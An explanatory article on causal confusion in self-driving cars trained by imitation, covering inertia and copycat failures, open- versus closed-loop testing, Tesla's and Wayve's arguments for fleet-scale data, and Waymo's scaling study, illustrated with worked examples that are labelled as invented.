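# Does fleet-scale driving data cure causal confusion in self-driving cars?

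## What causal confusion looks like in a car that learns by imitation

Causal confusion occurs when a model trained to imitate an expert relies on something that accompanies the expert's action in the training data but does not cause it. A self-driving car with this fault may stay stopped at a green light because it was already stopped. In its training recordings, a stationary car was almost always still stationary a tenth of a second later, so standing still predicted "don't accelerate" very well. Low speed is a spurious cue in this case, meaning an input that predicts the expert's action in the recordings but stops predicting the right action when circumstances change.

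Causal confusion matters in practice because companies now train self-driving cars on recorded driving. Tesla and the British company Wayve use very large collections of it, and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published a study in which planning improves with scale. Whether recordings on that scale reduce causal confusion is disputed. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still lists it among the field's open challenges.

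The simplest way to train such a car is behaviour cloning. Engineers record what a human driver saw and did, then adjust a neural network to match the driver's action in each recorded situation, typically by minimising the average squared difference between its output and that action. If the driver turned the wheel four degrees left on entering a bend, the network should output four degrees left when it receives the same camera image. This procedure doesn't distinguish what caused the driver's action from what merely coincided with it. The curve of the road, the shadow of a hedge and the car's own earlier steering may all predict the four degrees, and the network can lower its error by using any of them.

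In end-to-end driving, one trained network converts sensor input into a planned path or control commands, without hand-written driving rules in between. Given images of a cyclist ahead, such a network outputs a path that swings wide of her, whereas a conventional system would detect the cyclist in one program and apply a clearance rule in another. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to ALVINN, an early network that turned road images into steering commands. The paper adds that many current systems keep internal structure, such as maps and tracked objects, but still count as end-to-end because training shapes that structure around the final plan.

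Fleet data is driving recorded by a company's test vehicles or its customers' cars. When a commuter waits behind a refuse lorry and then edges round it, her car stores the video together with her steering and braking. Behaviour cloning uses her actions as the labels, so nobody has to label the video by hand.

A trained model can be tested open-loop or closed-loop. An open-loop test compares the model's output with a recording, so the model's errors do not change what it sees next. Suppose the recorded driver braked for a pedestrian crossing and the model would have accelerated. The test counts an error and moves on to the next recorded frame, in which the car has slowed anyway. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, in simulation or on a road, and the same error carries the car onto the crossing. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that an open-loop test therefore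 cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery from a mistake.

When a model drives for itself, there is also covariate shift, which means the situations it gets into differ from those in its training data. Recordings of good drivers include few examples of a car half a metre from the kerb, so a model that drifts there has learned little about how to respond and drifts further.

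### More input, worse driving

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) tied covariate shift to mistaken causes. It begins with an imagined example in which two networks of identical design learn from the same drives. One receives images of the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low training error. On the road, the network without the dashboard drives well, but the other brakes only when the brake light is already on. The extra information makes it drive worse because it has learned to treat an effect of braking as the cause.

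That pair is an illustration, but the experiments reproduce its structure in simpler settings: MountainCar, where an underpowered car must climb a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, de Haan and colleagues trained two networks with the same architecture on the same demonstrations. The "confounded" network also received the expert's previous action, which appeared in the Atari games as a small number on the screen. The "original" network received random noise instead or, in the Atari games, the unaltered picture.

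Both networks reached near-zero error on demonstrations held back from training. In Pong, the confounded network predicted these demonstrations better than the original network but played worse. As the number of demonstrations grew, the original network approached the expert's score. The confounded network needed many more demonstrations to do as well in some tasks, and in others more data did not close the gap, at least over the range tested.

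The researchers had planted the spurious cue themselves, so their experiments show that the fault can occur, but not how common it is in real driving. For evidence on that, they cited a result from Dequan Wang and colleagues, who used the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that received the car's own past path predicted driving held back from training better than one that did not (perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 0.834 against 0.989). When the two networks drove, the one without the past path went nearly twice as far, with fewer than half the interventions and about half the collisions. Results varied widely between runs, especially for collisions, but the network without the past path did better on every driving measure.

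The dashboard brake light is a reliable cue in the recordings but fails on the road because its link to braking depends on the expert driving. Only some of what she perceives at each moment causes her action, but the previous moment shapes all of it. When she presses the brake, the light comes on, and she is likely to still be braking a moment later. Once the model takes over, its own actions determine what came before. The light then comes on only if the model has already braked, so it can't help the model decide when to start braking.

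Formally, p(A | X) is the chance of action A given that X appears in the recording, while p(A | do(X)) is the chance of A when somebody sets X by hand. For example, if a passenger could switch the brake light on and off, the driver's braking would not change. Coping with covariate shift requires the second quantity, but recordings supply the first. De Haan and colleagues tested whether statistics could identify the real causes from recordings of MountainCar. The planted cue shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's action, more than one of the two real causes did (0.377 bits). Once the previous state and action were known, each of the three variables added almost nothing (0.013 to 0.027 bits), so the standard method would have identified none of them as a cause. They succeeded by letting candidate policies act and scoring the outcomes, which took tens of episodes in MountainCar and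 Hopper. Asking an expert about selected situations also helped, though not in the Atari games.

### Inertia, copying and failing to see

One of the two forms of causal confusion that matter most in cars is the inertia problem, which Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) named in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. A car that has stopped stays stopped, because in the data low speed goes with not accelerating. In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) attribute a timeout to inertia if the car had almost zero speed for at least 15 seconds before its time ran out. They also warn that a car that applies more throttle will stall less but hit other cars more, so a falling stall rate alone is poor evidence of a cure.

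In the copycat problem, the model repeats the expert's previous action, which it can infer from the recent past. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) introduced the term in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* and gave two conditions for the problem: the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time, and the input lets the model recover the previous action. Two successive video frames are often enough to recover it, because they show whether the car is slowing. In six simulated robot tasks, the imitator's next action was easier to predict from its own past actions than the expert's was from the expert's past actions. In the Hopper task, the prediction error for the imitator was about an eighth of that for the expert. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, some imitators never started from rest.

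A copycat can also fail while the car is moving. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes a car that approaches a pedestrian and brakes late or not at all, because it was not braking a moment earlier. The paper distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, because a copycat also has low error on new recordings.

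Inertia differs from a failure of perception, though the two can look the same to a bystander. A car that mistakes a green light for red responds correctly to a light it has misread. A car with inertia may detect the green light correctly but give it too little weight when deciding whether to move. Better vision would help the first car but might do nothing for the second.

Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving*, tried to distinguish inertia from misperception in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their baseline network, which received its own speed and its last commands, failed through inertia in 17% of trips on empty streets in familiar weather and 40% in new weather. A redesigned network, which first had to predict whether to stop or go, reduced these rates to 1% and 8%. They then inspected 50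 episodes in which the redesigned car still got stuck at traffic lights, and looked up which training images most resembled the patch of the scene that the network weighted most. When the light was green, the closest matches contained a red light in 56% of cases and a pedestrian crossing in another 18%. Most of the remaining apparent inertia was therefore probably misperception. Misperception would likely account for a smaller share in an ordinary network, because this one had already been trained against inertia.

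### A worked example, with invented numbers

In a hypothetical log of ordinary driving, recorded at 10 frames a second, the car is stationary in a fifth of all frames, and every stop lasts 200 frames, or 20 seconds. During each stop, the driver holds the brake for 199 frames and presses the accelerator in the last one.

Now consider a model that always repeats its last action. An hour of the log has 36,000 frames, of which 7,200 are stationary, spread over 36 stops. The model gets 36 stationary frames wrong, one per stop, so it is right in 99.5% of stationary frames, and these errors make up only 0.1% of the hour. A model that stays put whenever its speed is zero would get the same 36 frames wrong, so a model with the copycat problem and one with the inertia problem would score the same on this log.

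The fault is hard to see in the open-loop test partly because 36 errors barely change an average over 36,000 frames. An error also has no effect on the next frame. After the model wrongly holds the brake, the next recorded frame shows the car pulling away, because the human driver pulled away. The last recorded action is now "accelerate", so the model can copy it and be correct again.

In a closed-loop test, no human driver gets the car moving again after a stop. The model brakes at the first red light, and because its last action was "brake", it brakes again in every frame after that, so the car stays at the first of the 36 stops for the rest of the hour.

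Suppose a rival model does use the traffic light, but misjudges it in 1% of frames, scattered at random. It makes two errors per stop where the copying model makes one, so it scores 99.0% and loses the open-loop comparison. On the road, though, it does move off, perhaps a tenth of a second late. In *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) generalise this argument. They call the frames that copying gets wrong "changepoints", and argue that behaviour cloning selects the copying model whenever the share of changepoints is smaller than the average error of the best-driving policy. Here the figures are 0.5% and 1%, so training selects the model that never moves the car. They concede that the argument is not fully rigorous, since some other solution might both fit the data better and drive well.

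Simulator measurements are consistent with the example. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that two models with identical prediction error can drive very differently, and Cultrera and colleagues saw success rates differ by 20 points where open-loop error differed by 0.0001. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for seven recent systems and found no significant link between distance from the recorded path and closed-loop score (rank correlation −0.36, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with a higher score). *Driving on Memory* (2026) recounts that even a planner without a camera can do well on such a measure.

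Part of the trouble is the metric. Wang and colleagues also looked at a newer score, NAVSIM, which simulates each plan for four seconds among replayed traffic and penalizes collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress. It correlated closely with closed-loop results (0.90) across eight systems, though that is a small sample. The recordings are also part of the trouble. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) found an even weaker link between prediction error and driving than earlier studies had, and one reason they give is that recorded driving is nearly all uneventful. Pull-away frames, like other eventful moments, are rare in such recordings.

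### Does the fault shrink as recordings grow?

The experiments above used small datasets, such as the standard CARLA training set, which holds 100 hours of driving. The question for Tesla, Wayve and Waymo is whether causal confusion shrinks as recordings grow from hours to hundreds of thousands of hours. This question has three versions, and the invented log shows why their answers can differ.

Recording the same kinds of driving for longer doesn't make the copying rule less accurate. One hour of the log contains 36 pull-aways and 100,000 hours contain 3.6 million, but the rule is still right in 99.5% of stationary frames. The extra data can help only by improving the alternative to copying, which would happen if millions of examples taught a network to read traffic lights with fewer mistakes.

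A fleet records more varied driving, including creeping queues and brief pauses at junctions. If the average stop fell from 200 frames to 20, copying would be right in only 95% of stationary frames, and the model that misreads 1% of lights would be clearly more accurate. The mix can also be changed without new recordings. Wen and colleagues (2021) gave changepoint frames more weight in training, which made their cars drive better.

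With more data, a larger network may detect a small, distant light more reliably. If its error fell from 1% to 0.2%, looking at the light would beat copying the previous action on the unchanged log. Extra capacity does little for the copying rule, which is already very simple, although a larger network might also infer the previous action from video more accurately.

As a company's fleet grows, it collects more hours of driving on more kinds of road. If the company then trains a larger network on that data and its cars stall less often, the improvement could have come from the extra hours, the variety of roads, or the larger network.

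## The case for fleet data, as Tesla and Wayve make it

Tesla argues that a large enough fleet will record the rare situations from which a network can learn why drivers act as they do. Wayve puts more emphasis on variety in the data. Its main evidence is that one model can drive in cities and countries where the company has recorded little or nothing. Neither argument relies on recording more of the same driving.

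### Tesla's account of its own software

Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes while a human driver watches, ready to take over. In version 12, Tesla replaced its program for city streets with "a single end-to-end neural network trained on millions of video clips", according to the release notes in Tesla North's *2024.15.15 Release Notes* (2024). The network replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written C++ code.

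In August 2023, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, demonstrated an early build of FSD V12 in a live-streamed drive through Palo Alto with Ashok Elluswamy, the head of the software team. Kothari (2023) reported in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* that Musk said the software had no line of code for stopping at stop signs, slowing for speed bumps or leaving room for cyclists, and had learned to do these things from videos of human driving. Musk also said that the recordings needed to be good, and that adding more mediocre ones would not improve the car's driving.

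At one stop sign, the car slowed, rolled over the painted line and carried on. Elluswamy, citing Tesla's data, said that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs, and Musk said that Tesla had trained the system specially to obey them because regulators insisted. A rolling stop isn't necessarily causal confusion, since the network may have copied what drivers do for the same reason that they do it. But the episode suggests that a network will learn whatever is common in a fleet's recordings unless engineers step in. At another junction, the car almost jumped a red light and Musk intervened. A single video isn't enough to tell whether the car misread the light or responded to something that usually accompanies a green one.

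Elluswamy gave a fuller argument at ICCV, a computer-vision conference, in October 2025. Tesla's network receives video from seven or eight cameras, the planned route, and the car's speed and other motion data. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) estimated that 30 seconds of this input is about two billion tokens, the small units of data a network processes. The output is roughly two tokens, one for steering and one for acceleration. With so much input, a network can find many patterns that happen to predict the driver's action, and he warned against learning "spurious correlations" among them. He said Tesla's advantage was the "Niagara Falls of data" from its fleet.

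Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, said that the network has to "causally understand" which part of the input is the reason for the action. For example, it should learn that it is braking because the vehicle ahead has its turn signal on. In a June talk with the same title, he gave the example of a network that wrongly learns to brake because tree branches are shaking.

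Elluswamy is describing causal confusion, though he doesn't use that term or mention inertia or copying. Both of his examples concern things outside the car, whereas in the inertia and copycat problems the spurious cue is the car's own motion. Tesla's network receives that motion directly as speed and indirectly through 30 seconds of video, so it can recover the driver's previous action, which is one of the two conditions Wen and colleagues gave for copying. Tesla can't simply remove the history because, as Elluswamy points out, a car at a stop sign needs to remember who arrived first.

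Tesla began releasing FSD version 15, its newest, to some American customers on 21 November 2026, and Musk said wide release would follow in December. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) quotes the company's headline claim of "25x better handling of safety critical cases". The release notes use the same figure for the improvement in the rate of critical interventions. Tesla has not said what counts as a critical intervention or what baseline it used.

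Even if the claim is true, it is weak evidence for fleet data. Tesla credits the gain to a new vision encoder, which turns camera images into features the rest of the network can use, and says it trained the encoder on millions of internet videos. These videos can teach a network what a chain on the road looks like, but they don't normally come with a record of the driver's steering and braking. The driving network has also grown. Musk has said that version 15 has roughly ten times as many parameters (adjustable values) as its predecessor, though techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View* notes that Tesla hasn't published the numbers. In August, Tesla had already credited improvements in version 14.3.7 to upgraded reinforcement learning, or training by reward, according to Tessie's *Version 2026.21.5* (2026). The 25-fold figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from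 these changes and how much came from more recorded driving.

### How a fleet could teach the right cause

In the invented log of ordinary driving, the car starts from a stop 36 times an hour. A 30-second clip therefore contains 0.3 starts on average, and a million clips contain about 300,000.

Each of those starts contradicts the rule "if stationary, stay stationary". But a network can get the car moving without learning to read traffic lights. When a light turns green, the car in the next lane usually moves off too, so "go when the neighbour goes" is a fairly accurate rule. Suppose this rule fails in 1% of starts, because the neighbour is looking at her phone and doesn't move when the light turns green, but the recorded driver does. A thousand clips contain 3 such cases, and a million contain 3,000.

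With only 3 cases, the network can keep following the neighbour and memorise the exceptions, perhaps by a shop sign or a parked van. If all 3 happened at dusk, the rule "ignore the neighbour at dusk" would also fit the data perfectly. The 3,000 cases come from many junctions, in different weather and at different times of day. Memorising them would take thousands of separate adjustments, whereas reading the traffic light accounts for all of them and for the 297,000 ordinary starts. A large enough network therefore gains more by learning the cause.

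As with copying, however, more clips don't make the cue less accurate. The neighbour still misleads in only 1% of starts, so a network that misreads 2% of lights would make fewer mistakes by following her. Engineers can make the light the more reliable cue by choosing which clips to train on.

If they keep every clip in which the neighbour misleads and one in a hundred of the rest, the million clips shrink to about 13,000, with roughly 3,000 misleading starts and 3,000 ordinary ones. Following the neighbour now fails in half of all starts, so a network that relies on the lights does far better, even if it misreads 2% of them. The same selection from a thousand clips would leave about 13, few enough for a network to memorise, so a company that discards nearly all its clips needs to start with a very large supply.

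Tesla describes this kind of selection. Elluswamy said the company uses explicit triggers, small neural networks that look for specific scenarios, and a continuous comparison between what the model predicted and what happened. In February 2026, he gave a school bus and a crossing fire engine as examples of interesting footage. He said most driving is "boring" and that collecting all of it to filter afterwards would be a tremendous waste.

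He estimated that the fleet drives about 500 years a day. Tesla's *The Future of Transport* puts the fleet at over six million vehicles, so his estimate comes to about 44 minutes a day per car, which is plausible. Something that happens once in 500 years of driving would then happen about once a day somewhere in the fleet. According to the same page, Tesla trains FSD on the equivalent of over 100 years of driving scenarios. If the actual figure is close to 100, the training set is about a fifth of what the fleet drives in a day.

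### What the argument assumes

A trigger has to respond to the instructive cases. An engineer can write one for school buses, but she can write one for misleading neighbours only if she already suspects that the model is following them. Comparing the model's prediction with the driver's action doesn't require that suspicion. If the model would have waited and the driver went, the car can save the clip, whatever the reason for the mistake. The comparison is therefore the most promising of Tesla's methods for finding spurious cues that nobody has thought of.

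It is less promising for copying. In the invented log, a copying model disagrees with the driver for only a tenth of a second per stop. That looks like a small difference in reaction time, so a trigger that ignored disagreements shorter than half a second would never fire. In his 2025 talk, Elluswamy did not say how large or how long a disagreement must be for Tesla to collect the clip.

The recorded drivers must also have acted for the right reasons. Some people look up from their phones and go because the car next to them went. In those clips, the other car's movement causes the driver to go, so a network that learns to respond to it has imitated the driver correctly. More clips of such drivers would only reinforce that behaviour. Tesla would have to favour clips of drivers who watch the light, much as it had to train specially for full stops at stop signs.

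The case also assumes that the network is large enough. A small network may not be able to read a distant light, judge a cyclist's intentions and remember the order of arrival at a junction all at once, however many examples it sees. In June 2026, Elluswamy said that the model needs enough capacity to improve on all such cases together, because otherwise fixing one problem creates another. The car's computer limits the size of Tesla's network, which must run in real time on little power. Older cars with Tesla's Hardware 3 computer get a cut-down version of the software. Musk has said that this computer has about one-eighth of the effective memory bandwidth of its successor, and in April he admitted that it would never run FSD without supervision, as Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026) reports.

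Finally, the cause has to appear in the input. Suppose a tall lorry hides the traffic light from the cameras, but the driver can see it by leaning to one side. The recording then shows the driver pulling away for no visible reason, and the neighbouring car's movement may be the best predictor left. If so, a million such clips would teach the network to follow that car. The cause may also have occurred too long ago to be in the input. Elluswamy said that even 30 seconds of history is not necessarily enough. At a busy junction, for example, the car that should go next may have arrived a minute ago.

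### Wayve's evidence from new places

Wayve, which develops driving software for carmakers, trained an early model to drive around the block using less than 40 hours of driving that employees had recorded around Cambridge, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*. The company now argues that a model trained on broad enough driving data needs little local data to drive somewhere new.

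The clearest test came when Wayve expanded from Britain to the United States in October 2024. It first ran the model "zero-shot", here meaning with no prior exposure to driving on the right, and performance lagged. Performance improved fivefold after training on 100 hours of American driving, and EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that a further 400 hours "led to a 40X improvement". The wording does not make clear whether the 40-fold gain is measured from the zero-shot start or from the 100-hour mark. Wayve collected the 500 hours over eight weeks.

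Wayve said on Glassdoor's *Wayve Company Updates* that by the end the model was "approaching our UK performance benchmark". UKTN's *Wayve's AI driving model successfully adapts to US behaviours* (2025) made the stronger claim that its performance was equivalent to that in the British tests.

These figures are all multiples of "performance", which could mean miles between interventions, the rate of some type of error or a composite score. Without the measure and a starting value, nobody can convert a 40-fold gain into mistakes per hour or compare it with Tesla's 25-fold claim. The comparison with Britain is more informative because it relates the American result to a level Wayve had already reached there.

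According to Automotive World, Wayve also reported that its model did three times as well in Germany as in its initial American tests, and that performance on a new type of vehicle improved eightfold after 100 hours of data from that vehicle. The German result may be partly due to the American data, from which the model had already learned to drive on the right.

Autonomous Vehicle International reported that training on British, American and German driving together improved performance in all three regions more than training on local data alone. This is the most useful result on how data helps, and it suggests that variety helps, unless the mixed set was simply larger. At the invented log's rate, 500 hours would contain 18,000 starts but only 180 cases of a misleading neighbour, so if the model did learn the causes of drivers' actions, it probably learned most of them before it reached America.

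Wayve has since tested hands-off driving in 90 major cities over three months, according to slides by Fabris. In 61% of those cities, Wayve had either no data, as in Varese in Italy, or only limited data from partners, as in Seattle. Wayve (2025) presents this tour as a single model "applying that knowledge anywhere". In a 2026 funding announcement published by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, the company claimed zero-shot driving in more than 500 cities, with a model trained on data from over 70 countries. "Zero-shot" has a looser meaning there. It means that Wayve did no city-specific fine-tuning before deployment, so a city can qualify even if the training data includes some of its streets.

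Tesla makes a similar claim about China. Elluswamy said the company had "literally zero China data" when it first shipped its software there, and he called the result pure generalisation.

### From better driving to the right reasons

Moving to a new country is a hard test for a network that relies on cues tied to one place. British traffic lights usually stand near the stop line, while American ones often hang on the far side of the junction. A network that had learned to watch one patch of the image would do badly after the move. One that drives well in both countries has probably learned something closer to the light itself. Wayve's model performed poorly at first in America, which suggests that some of what it had learned in Britain did not carry over. It may have relied on a spurious cue, or it may not have known local rules such as turning right on red.

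The cues behind inertia and copying predict the driver's action as well in Varese as in London, so a model could rely heavily on its own speed and still adapt well to foreign signs and road markings. Wayve's tests do rule out the most extreme case, a car that never leaves its first red light, because that failure would have been obvious on real roads. They are much weaker evidence against less extreme failures, such as hesitating for two seconds at a green light or braking late because the car was not braking a moment earlier.

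Wayve does not mention causal confusion or inertia in its claims about new cities and countries. For both companies, better driving is indirect evidence that the model has stopped relying on spurious cues. Dropping those cues should improve driving, but sharper vision or better knowledge of local rules could improve it too.

Elluswamy's best example of causal understanding has the same difficulty. In a video he showed at all three talks, a car ahead loses control on a motorway, hits the barrier and bounces back towards the Tesla's lane. The Tesla starts braking fairly hard, at roughly 4 metres per second squared, before the other car reaches the barrier. Elluswamy argues that the network must have understood that the other car was spinning and not just changing lanes. That is a reasonable reading, and early braking is useful, but the network could also have reacted to something else in the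 scene, such as spray from the road or other cars' brake lights. Testing this would require changing these details one at a time and checking whether the car still braked.

Elluswamy also said in the same 2025 talk that if a team only trains on more and more human driving, its open-loop performance "might look amazing" but may not translate well to how the car actually drives. Tesla therefore also uses a learned simulator and reinforcement learning, which makes it even harder to tell how much of any improvement comes from the fleet. Waymo's scaling study provides more direct evidence because it measures how planning changes as the training data grows.

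## Waymo's scaling study and what its closed-loop score measures

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes 84 networks of different sizes, trained on driving that Waymo had recorded. The researchers tested networks from this series in simulation and found that those trained with more computation failed less often. This is better evidence than a multiple of undefined "performance", because the paper defines what counts as a failure. But the count combines cars that stay stopped with other failures, so it can't show directly whether inertia became rarer.

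### What the networks receive and predict

To keep the quality high, the researchers used only miles driven entirely by human safety drivers. From nearly 6 million trips they sampled 59.8 million segments of 30 seconds, including busy junctions in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, roadworks, freeways and encounters with emergency vehicles. The total is 447,000 hours, which the abstract rounds up to about 500,000. That is 51 years of driving, or roughly half of what Tesla gives for its training set. The cars covered 5.6 million miles in that time, an average of 12.5 miles an hour, so the recordings must contain a lot of slow traffic and waiting.

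The networks in the study receive data from a separate perception system instead of camera images. The data describe the position, heading, speed and size of each road user over the past 5 seconds, the shape of the road, and the state of the traffic lights. From this, each network predicts the next 11 seconds of motion for eight road users, which can include the Waymo car itself.

A network that receives a traffic light's color as data does not have to find a small lamp in an image. Misperception should therefore be less of a problem here than in Cultrera and colleagues' redesigned car, where it probably explained most of the remaining stalls. Copying is just as easy, though, because the input includes the car's own recent positions and speeds.

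The network represents motion in half-second steps, each encoded as one "token" from a fixed list. The coding scheme, Verlet wrapping, expresses each step relative to the one before, so a token of zero means "move as you just moved". A parked car and a car cruising at constant speed both produce a string of zeros. This makes copying the previous motion very easy to encode, but it doesn't prove that the network relies on copying.

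Training is a form of behaviour cloning in which the network assigns a probability to every possible token. Its error, the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded token. In the invented log of ordinary driving, the driver pulls away in one of every 200 stationary frames. A network that ignores the traffic light does best in these frames by giving "stay" a probability of 99.5%. Its loss is then 0.005 in each frame in which the driver stays and 5.3 in the frame in which she goes, so that one frame accounts for 84% of the loss over the whole stop. Training on cross-entropy therefore favours learning about the light much more strongly than training on a simple count of wrong frames would.

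### How the loss falls

The computation in a training run depends on the network's size and the number of examples it processes, so a fixed compute budget can train a large network on few examples or a small one on many. Baniodeh and colleagues chose seven budgets, the largest more than 100 times the smallest, and at each one compared networks of different sizes, ranging across the study from 0.9 million to 118 million parameters. For a given budget, a network could be too small to have enough capacity or too large to train on enough examples, so the researchers fitted a U-shaped curve to the losses and took its lowest point as the best size.

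If C is the computing budget, the best choices grew as follows:

- best model size ∝ C^0.63 (±0.08)
- best number of training examples ∝ C^0.44 (±0.06)

With ten times the computation, the best network is therefore about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. These two factors multiply to nearly 12 rather than 10, but the difference is within the margins of error.

For the same amount of training compute, the best driving network has about one-fiftieth as many parameters as the best language model and trains on far more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that this is partly because most of the recordings show uneventful driving, such as going straight, so a network needs a lot of data to learn the less common manoeuvres. If they are right, a network might learn as much from less data if the clips were more instructive, which is also the idea behind Tesla's triggers.

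The lowest loss at each budget fits this curve:

L(C) = aC^b + L∞

Here a, b and L∞ are estimated from the results. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as computation grows, and the loss approaches L∞ but never falls below it. A power law without L∞ fitted clearly worse, because the improvement was already slowing at the larger budgets. The full curve has three fitted parameters and only seven data points, so the estimate of L∞ is rough.

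The constant may reflect real unpredictability. Two attentive drivers at the same green light will start a few tenths of a second apart, and no amount of data would let a network predict exactly when each will go. If so, the largest networks already predict almost as well as possible.

Baniodeh and colleagues think the constant may instead come from the limits of their data. The dataset is finite, and training may repeat examples. The examples also overlap. Each covers 16 seconds, but a new one starts every 1.5 seconds, so consecutive examples share 14.5 seconds of driving. The 541 million training examples therefore contain much less independent driving than 541 million separate clips would.

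The other main cause they suspect is the simplified input, which matters most for causal confusion. Suppose a driver waits because a pedestrian at the kerb is waving her arms. The network receives the pedestrian's position, speed, heading and size, but not the wave. More recordings of this kind can't teach it the real cause, and it may learn to rely on something else that tends to accompany waiting. If missing causes account for much of the constant, Waymo would have to give the network richer input to lower it.

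The study doesn't isolate the effect of data. Its curve follows the best network at each amount of training compute, so model size and the number of examples grow together. The researchers also varied the number of examples by training for more or fewer steps, apparently drawing on the same pool each time. A network trained with little compute would then still be trained on examples from every city in the collection, whereas a company with a small fleet would have recorded fewer places. Studies from NVIDIA and Li Auto address the question about fleets more directly because they vary the amount of recorded driving.

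One smaller experiment suggests that a fleet can learn from other drivers on the road, not only its own. The researchers trained networks on other road users' motion, leaving out the Waymo car's path, and then tested them on predicting that path. The networks did reasonably well and improved with scale. Ten miles of observing others were as useful for training as two to three miles of the safety driver's own demonstrations. Waymo's own cars recorded all the observations, so the result may not apply to video from other vehicles.

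### From prediction to driving

The researchers first checked whether a lower loss brings the predicted paths closer to the recorded ones. For each road user, they drew 64 possible paths from the network and grouped them into 12 representative paths. One score, minADE, is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the 12. The other, wADE, averages the distance over all 12, giving more weight to the more likely paths. Both scores improved with more computation.

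A stopped car's minADE can be almost perfect even if 11 of the 12 predicted paths keep it at the light, as long as the other one pulls away on time. The weighted score would be worse if those 11 paths had most of the probability, but it is averaged over every road user in the test set, and cars pulling away are rare, so the error would have little effect on the average.

For the closed-loop test, Baniodeh and colleagues retrained the networks to follow a given route and plan only for the Waymo car. Every network received the same amount of this extra training, at most about a thousandth of its earlier training. Each then drove in 30-second simulations. Some of the other road users repeated their recorded movements, while learned models that could respond to the car controlled the others.

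Ten times a second, the network sampled 128 possible paths, a formula chose one, and the car followed it for a tenth of a second before the process began again. The formula gives each path a cost and selects the lowest:

cost = average distance to the sampled paths − α × (the path's progress − average progress)

The first term favours a typical path, one that lies close to most of the others. The second favours a path that gets further along the route, and α sets how much that counts. (The average progress is the same for every candidate, so it has no effect on which one wins.)

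In an invented example, a car is waiting at a light that has just turned green. Of its 128 sampled paths, 96 stay put and 32 pull away. Those 32 are identical, cover 24 metres, and lie 8 metres on average from the stationary ones. The average distance to the whole set is then 2 metres for a stationary path and 6 metres for a departing one. If α is zero, the car chooses the stationary path. Unless the network's predictions change, it makes the same choice a tenth of a second later and stays at the light. An α of 0.2 takes 4.8 metres off the departing path's 6, leaving 1.2, so the car sets off.

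The network makes the same predictions in both cases. With α at zero, the car goes only if more than half of the sampled paths pull away, while with α at 0.2 only a fifth need to. If 32 of 128 paths, or a quarter, also pulled away at a red light, the higher setting would send the car through it. A progress term can therefore hide inertia without making the network respond any more to the light. Samsami and colleagues similarly warned about cars that stall less because they apply more throttle.

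### Reading the failure count for signs of inertia

A simulated drive fails if the car causes a collision or progresses significantly more or less than the human driver did. The paper reports the total number of failures, η, and fits it with the same kind of curve as the loss, η(C) = aC^b + Kη. The total falls as computation, C, grows.

A car that never leaves a traffic light would normally fail for making too little progress, but so would one that waits too long for a gap in traffic or brakes for a harmless parked car. The paper doesn't report these cases, or the three types of failure, separately.

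The researchers also tuned α for each network until the ratio of drives with too much progress to drives with too little was similar across networks. This made the networks about equally assertive and the comparison fairer, since a timid network would otherwise look worse just because of its driving style. With similar ratios, the two kinds of progress failure must rise and fall roughly together. So unless the improvement came almost entirely from fewer collisions, the larger networks also had fewer drives with too little progress.

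That is modest evidence that scale helps with inertia. It is only modest because inertia could persist while the other causes of slow driving recede, as in this invented example:

| Failed drives | Small network | Large network |
|---|---:|---:|
| Too much progress | 60 | 30 |
| Too little progress, from inertia | 20 | 20 |
| Too little progress, from other causes | 40 | 10 |
| Collision | 30 | 15 |
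| Total | 150 | 75 |

The total halves, and too much progress remains as common as too little, but the larger network gets stuck through inertia as often as the smaller one.

The paper does not list the values of α, which would be informative. A network that tends to stay put needs a larger α to reach the required ratio, so smaller values for larger networks would suggest that their own predictions had become less inert. The paper also tunes and scores the networks on the same scenarios, which could inflate the results slightly, but this is probably a minor problem because only one number is tuned per network. The larger problem is that tuning compensates for the tendency to stay put, which a study of inertia would need to measure.

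Milder inertia could go undetected. A car that hesitates for two seconds at a green light and then drives normally at 10 metres a second ends up 20 metres behind the human driver. The paper gives no threshold for "significantly less", so that gap may not count as a failure. Wang and colleagues describe how such delays can build up on a longer trip, where a slightly slow car misses a green light, waits through the whole red phase and eventually runs out of time. A 30-second simulation usually ends before that can happen.

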